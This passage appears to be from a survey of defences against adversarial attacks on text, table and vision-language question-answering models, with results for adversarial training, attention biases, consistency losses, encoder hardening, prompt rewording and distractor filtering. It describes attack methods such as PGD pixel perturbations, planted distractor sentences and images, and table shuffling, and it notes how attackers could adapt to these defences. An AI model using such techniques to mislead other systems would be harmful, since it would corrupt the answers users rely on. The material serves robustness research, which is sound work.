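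| Training data | Unaltered | AddSent | Sentence at the start | Sentence at random | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

For the system trained on AddSent, moving the added sentence to the start of the passage lowered its score by 27.6 points, and changing the false answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. Position was therefore a much more important clue than the false answers. AddSentDiverse removed both clues, and the system trained on it did about equally well on all four attacks, though it lost 1.2 points on unaltered passages.

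AddSent often replaces words with their antonyms, so Wang and Bansal also marked each question word that had a synonym or antonym in the passage, and each passage word that had one in the question. They say these markers improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training, but the AddSent score rose by about two points with or without that training. The markers did recover most of the loss on unaltered passages.

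When the final system failed on AddSent, its answer came from the added sentence only a third of the time. Most of the other failures were on questions it also got wrong without the added sentence. But every test used sentences built the same way, from an altered question and a false answer. Misleading passages from a search engine aren't built this way, and the system might still take wrong answers from them.

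### Generated training examples for tables

For tables, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for writing code, to produce altered training examples. Their method, LETA, covers every kind of change in RobuT and uses a simple program to shuffle rows and columns. The table shows TAPEX's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions.

| Change | Before the change | After it | After it, with LETA training | Share of loss recovered |
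|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers abbreviated | 50.4% | 44.3% | 50.0% | 93% |
| Headers replaced by synonyms | 54.3% | 48.4% | 52.5% | 69% |
| Key words in the question replaced | 54.7% | 49.2% | 52.4% | 58% |
| Columns added | 57.4% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 54% |
| Columns split | 61.2% | 47.8% | 51.3% | 26% |
| Rows shuffled | 56.9% | 45.7% | 48.2% | 22% |
| Several changes combined | 52.0% | 39.5% | 42.3% | 22% |

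LETA lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 57.3% to 55.3%. It recovered little of the accuracy lost when rows were shuffled, although a program can generate any number of shuffled examples without error. The poor result for split columns may be due to the quality of the generated examples, as human judges rated 63.5% of them as good, compared with 90% of those written by people.

The generated examples cost about $1.50 per hundred reworded questions instead of $80, but some contained mistakes. One rewording changed "the 1900's" to "the nineteenth century", and training a model on that question with its old answer would teach it to overlook a change of meaning.

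Zhao and colleagues did not test whether training on some kinds of change protects against a kind left out of training. The combined changes are the closest thing to a new attack, and LETA helped only slightly against them. Some of the prompts also included examples by RobuT's annotators, which probably made the training data more like the test than an unknown attacker's changes would be.

### Attacked images and questions together

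In *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained BUTD, the system that won the 2017 VQA challenge, on two kinds of attack. They reworded questions by machine translation, much as Ribeiro and colleagues had, and used gradients to alter the image features extracted by an object detector. An attacker who controls only the image file can't set those features directly, so this is a simplified version of a pixel attack.

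| Test on VQA v2 | Ordinary training | Training with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Questions reworded | 54.0% | 63.2% |
| Image features altered, as in training | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Image features altered more strongly | 18.1% | 22.6% |

Training removed most of the damage from rewording but much less of the damage from changes to image features. The stronger attack, which allowed changes of up to 0.5 instead of 0.3 and took six steps instead of two, cancelled most of the protection.

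Training on attacked examples raised accuracy on unaltered questions, which is unusual. Random noise of similar size brought no such gain, so the improvement seems to have come from the attacked examples themselves. Accuracy was highest when these examples were used only in the middle of training, followed by ordinary data. It was lower, at 64.1%, when they were used until the end.

Tang and colleagues also trained one system on altered features alone and another on reworded questions alone, but reported only their accuracy without an attack, so it is unknown whether training on one kind of input protected the other. Human judges considered only 84% of a sample of the rewordings equivalent to the original questions, and training a system to keep its answer for the other 16% could make it overstable.

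### Building in an invariance

Instead of showing a model thousands of shuffled tables, a designer can remove the information about order that makes shuffling harmful. TAPAS labels each token with its row and column number, so it can learn, for example, that answers are often in the first few rows. TableFormer, which is based on TAPAS, instead uses the relation between two tokens, such as being in the same row or being a header and a cell below it. Each relation $r$ has a learned number $b_r$, the attention bias, which the model adds to the attention score $s_{ij}$:

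$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,s_{ij}+b_{r(i,j)}}}{\sum_k e^{\,s_{ik}+b_{r(i,k)}}}$$

Moving the "Norland" row in the medal table doesn't change the relation between "Norland" and its 9 gold medals, because they stay in the same row. The next table shows accuracy on RobuT's version of WikiTableQuestions and how much accuracy TAPAS loses under the same change.

| Change | TableFormer | TableFormer's loss | TAPAS's loss |
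|---|---|---|---|
| Rows shuffled | 51.0% → 50.9% | 0.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Columns shuffled | 51.2% → 51.0% | 0.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Columns split | 52.5% → 45.0% | 7.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Headers replaced by synonyms | 47.0% → 41.1% | 5.9 points | 6.2 points |

These biases work far better against shuffling than training on attacks does. Training with LETA recovered only 1.6 of the 7.4 points that TAPAS lost when the rows changed order. But the biases offer almost no protection against split columns or new headers, because those attacks change the words and cells themselves. A model that ignored order completely also could not answer a question about the last region listed.

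Passages and images have no invariance as clean as row order in tables. A table's rows are usually separate records, so reordering them leaves the answer to nearly every question unchanged. The order of a passage's sentences often affects their meaning. Flipping a photograph swaps left and right, which Tang and colleagues give as a reason for not training on flipped images. A two-pixel shift is harmless for nearly any question, but designing a model to ignore it would not protect the model against a misleading sticker.

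The nearest equivalent applies to whole documents. If a search returns five unrelated articles, or a user uploads five separate photographs, their order usually doesn't matter, and a designer could build the system so that order doesn't affect the answer. This would not stop a misleading article from doing harm, because whether an article is a distractor depends on the question.

### Training for consistent answers

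Huynh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the same answer with and without irrelevant images. They used 12,708 multiple-choice questions, showing each one with its relevant image alone and again with one, two, four and eight distractor images. Let $p_0(a)$ be the probability the model gives to option $a$ when it sees only the relevant image, and $p_n(a)$ the probability with $n$ distractors. The training loss is

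$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{n\in\{1,2,4,8\}}\ \sum_a p_0(a)\,\ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_n(a)}$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalises any difference between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the model gives Norland, Estmark and Suvania 80%, 10% and 10% with the scoreboard alone, but 50%, 40% and 10% with an extra photograph. The inner sum is then 0.24, and it would be zero if the photograph hadn't changed the probabilities. Training treats $p_0$ as fixed in this term, so the model can't reduce the penalty by becoming less certain when it sees only the scoreboard.

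The next table gives averages over five benchmarks. A question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every option order tested.

| Training | No distractors | Five distractors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 51.4% | 19.3 points |
| Distractor images only | 72.0% | 64.1% | 7.9 points |
| Distractor images and consistency term | 74.8% | 67.0% | 7.8 points |

The paper reports a gain of 16 points with five distractors, but training on distractor images without the consistency term produced almost 13 of those points. The term added about three points whether or not distractors were present, so on average it improved accuracy but did not reduce the effect of distractors.

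The consistency term's main benefit may be to preserve existing skills. On MIMIC, a counting benchmark, training on distractor images alone lowered accuracy without distractors from 68.0% to 61.2%, and adding the consistency term brought it back to 67.9%. But on What'sUp, which tests spatial relations, accuracy without distractors was still lower after the full method (88.4%) than before training (92.2%).

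More than half of the average gain comes from CLEVR, where accuracy with five distractors rose from 36.4% to 79.5%. The model also improved by 16 points on CLEVR without distractors, so part of that rise came from getting better at comparing sizes. The headline result uses the best of four values of $\lambda$.

None of the five benchmarks supplied training questions, so they test generality better than the training task would. But the experiment covers only one model, multiple-choice questions and randomly chosen distractor images. Images selected to mislead, or an object edited into the relevant picture, could cause more errors. The loss requires only two versions of a question, one with distractors and one without, so researchers could also apply it to passages or tables.

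### Hardening the image encoder

Pixel attacks usually work by disturbing the features that the image encoder passes to the language model. Adversarial training of the encoder tries to keep those features stable. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi_\theta$ the one in training, the aim can take this form:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|^2$$

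For each picture $x$, an attack such as PGD searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that moves the encoder's features furthest from the originals. Training then adjusts the encoder to reduce that distance. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) describes Robust CLIP as a method that trains an encoder on attacked pictures in this general way, without labels. Such training takes a lot of computation and often requires millions of examples.

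Training an image encoder to resist small pixel changes can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose two photographs of a hazy scoreboard differ only in whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, and no pixel value differs by more than 10. A picture halfway between them differs from each by at most 5, so if the training allows changes of up to 8, it counts as an altered version of both. The encoder can't give that picture the features of both a 3 and an 8, so it must bring the features of the two photographs closer together, which makes it worse at telling them apart even when nobody has attacked the image.

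Ordinary encoders provide little protection by themselves. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built vision-language models with four different encoders and attacked them using a stronger form of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from between 65% and 74% to between 21% and 30%. Accuracy also fell from 74.4% to 30.3% in a model with two encoders, even though the attack changed only one encoder's input and the other, CLIP, received the clean image.

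### Changing the prompt

Rewording the question is a defence against pixel attacks that needs much less computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked LLaVA-7B's images using the original questions, then asked the model versions reworded by another language model. In some cases they told the rewording model that the image was, or might be, adversarially altered.

| Question | Unaltered images | PGD | Stronger PGD |
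|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| Reworded | 68.3% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Rewritten, "will be" altered | 70.0% | 58.8% | 50.7% |
| Rewritten, "could be" altered | 69.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Lengthened | 57.1% | 48.5% | 42.2% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the middle two versions as warnings to LLaVA, but their printed instructions give the warning to the model that rewrites the question. LLaVA would receive it only if the rewritten question repeated it. Rewording the question without a warning helped nearly as much. In a separate test on image descriptions, putting a meaningless string of letters and numbers before the prompt helped slightly more than a warning.

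Most likely, the attacker had fitted the pixel changes to one exact prompt, so any new wording spoiled the fit. An attacker who expects rewording can prepare for it. Attention Hijacking, for example, still worked on most reworded questions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report no attack designed to withstand the new prompts, so their figures probably overstate the protection.

Explicit warnings helped Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with damaged tables, but only slightly helped models count the parts of objects in altered pictures.

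### Filtering out distractors

A system can also remove distractors before it answers. When Huynh and colleagues kept only the image that Qwen2.5-VL had chosen, its accuracy with five extra images rose from 51.4% to 66.9% under the same strict scoring. This nearly matches the result of consistency training and requires no training.

However, filtering depends on picking the right image. LLaVA-OneVision often picked the wrong one, so discarding the others usually removed the evidence, and the model did worse than with no filter. InternVL3 did not improve consistently.

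For passages, Won and colleagues use a small classifier to check the retrieved documents for distractors. If it rates one as likely, the system declines to answer. Otherwise a larger language model answers, or declines because the evidence is missing. The system was up to 69.4 percentage points more accurate than language models that handled everything in one step, and up to twice as fast as a comparable system.

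That gain depends heavily on what counts as correct. In NQ-wiki, a general-knowledge test built on Wikipedia articles, 58% of cases contain a distractor alongside the right evidence, and only declining to answer is marked correct in these cases. A model that ignored the distractor and gave the right answer would be marked wrong. The filter therefore prevents wrong answers without recovering right ones, so an attacker could block an answer by planting one misleading document. Won and colleagues suggest removing the distractors as a follow-up step.

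The classifier used as a filter was trained only on documents that contradict the right answer, then tested on those and on documents that negate the answer or describe a different subject. Testing on these variants is sensible, but the headline figures combine all three kinds, so they can't show how well the filter handles the kinds it wasn't trained on.

### Reasoning and code for tables

Letting a model use code or reason for longer can also make it more robust on tables, although neither is mainly a defence. Dutta and colleagues found that access to code helped Claude Opus 4.6 with damaged tables, but GPT-5.4 lost almost as large a share of its accuracy to the damage with code as without it.

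Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's answers about the table images in *TableVista*, but those images contained no added distractors. In *TrustDABench*, irrelevant rows caused the largest losses even though every model could write and run code.
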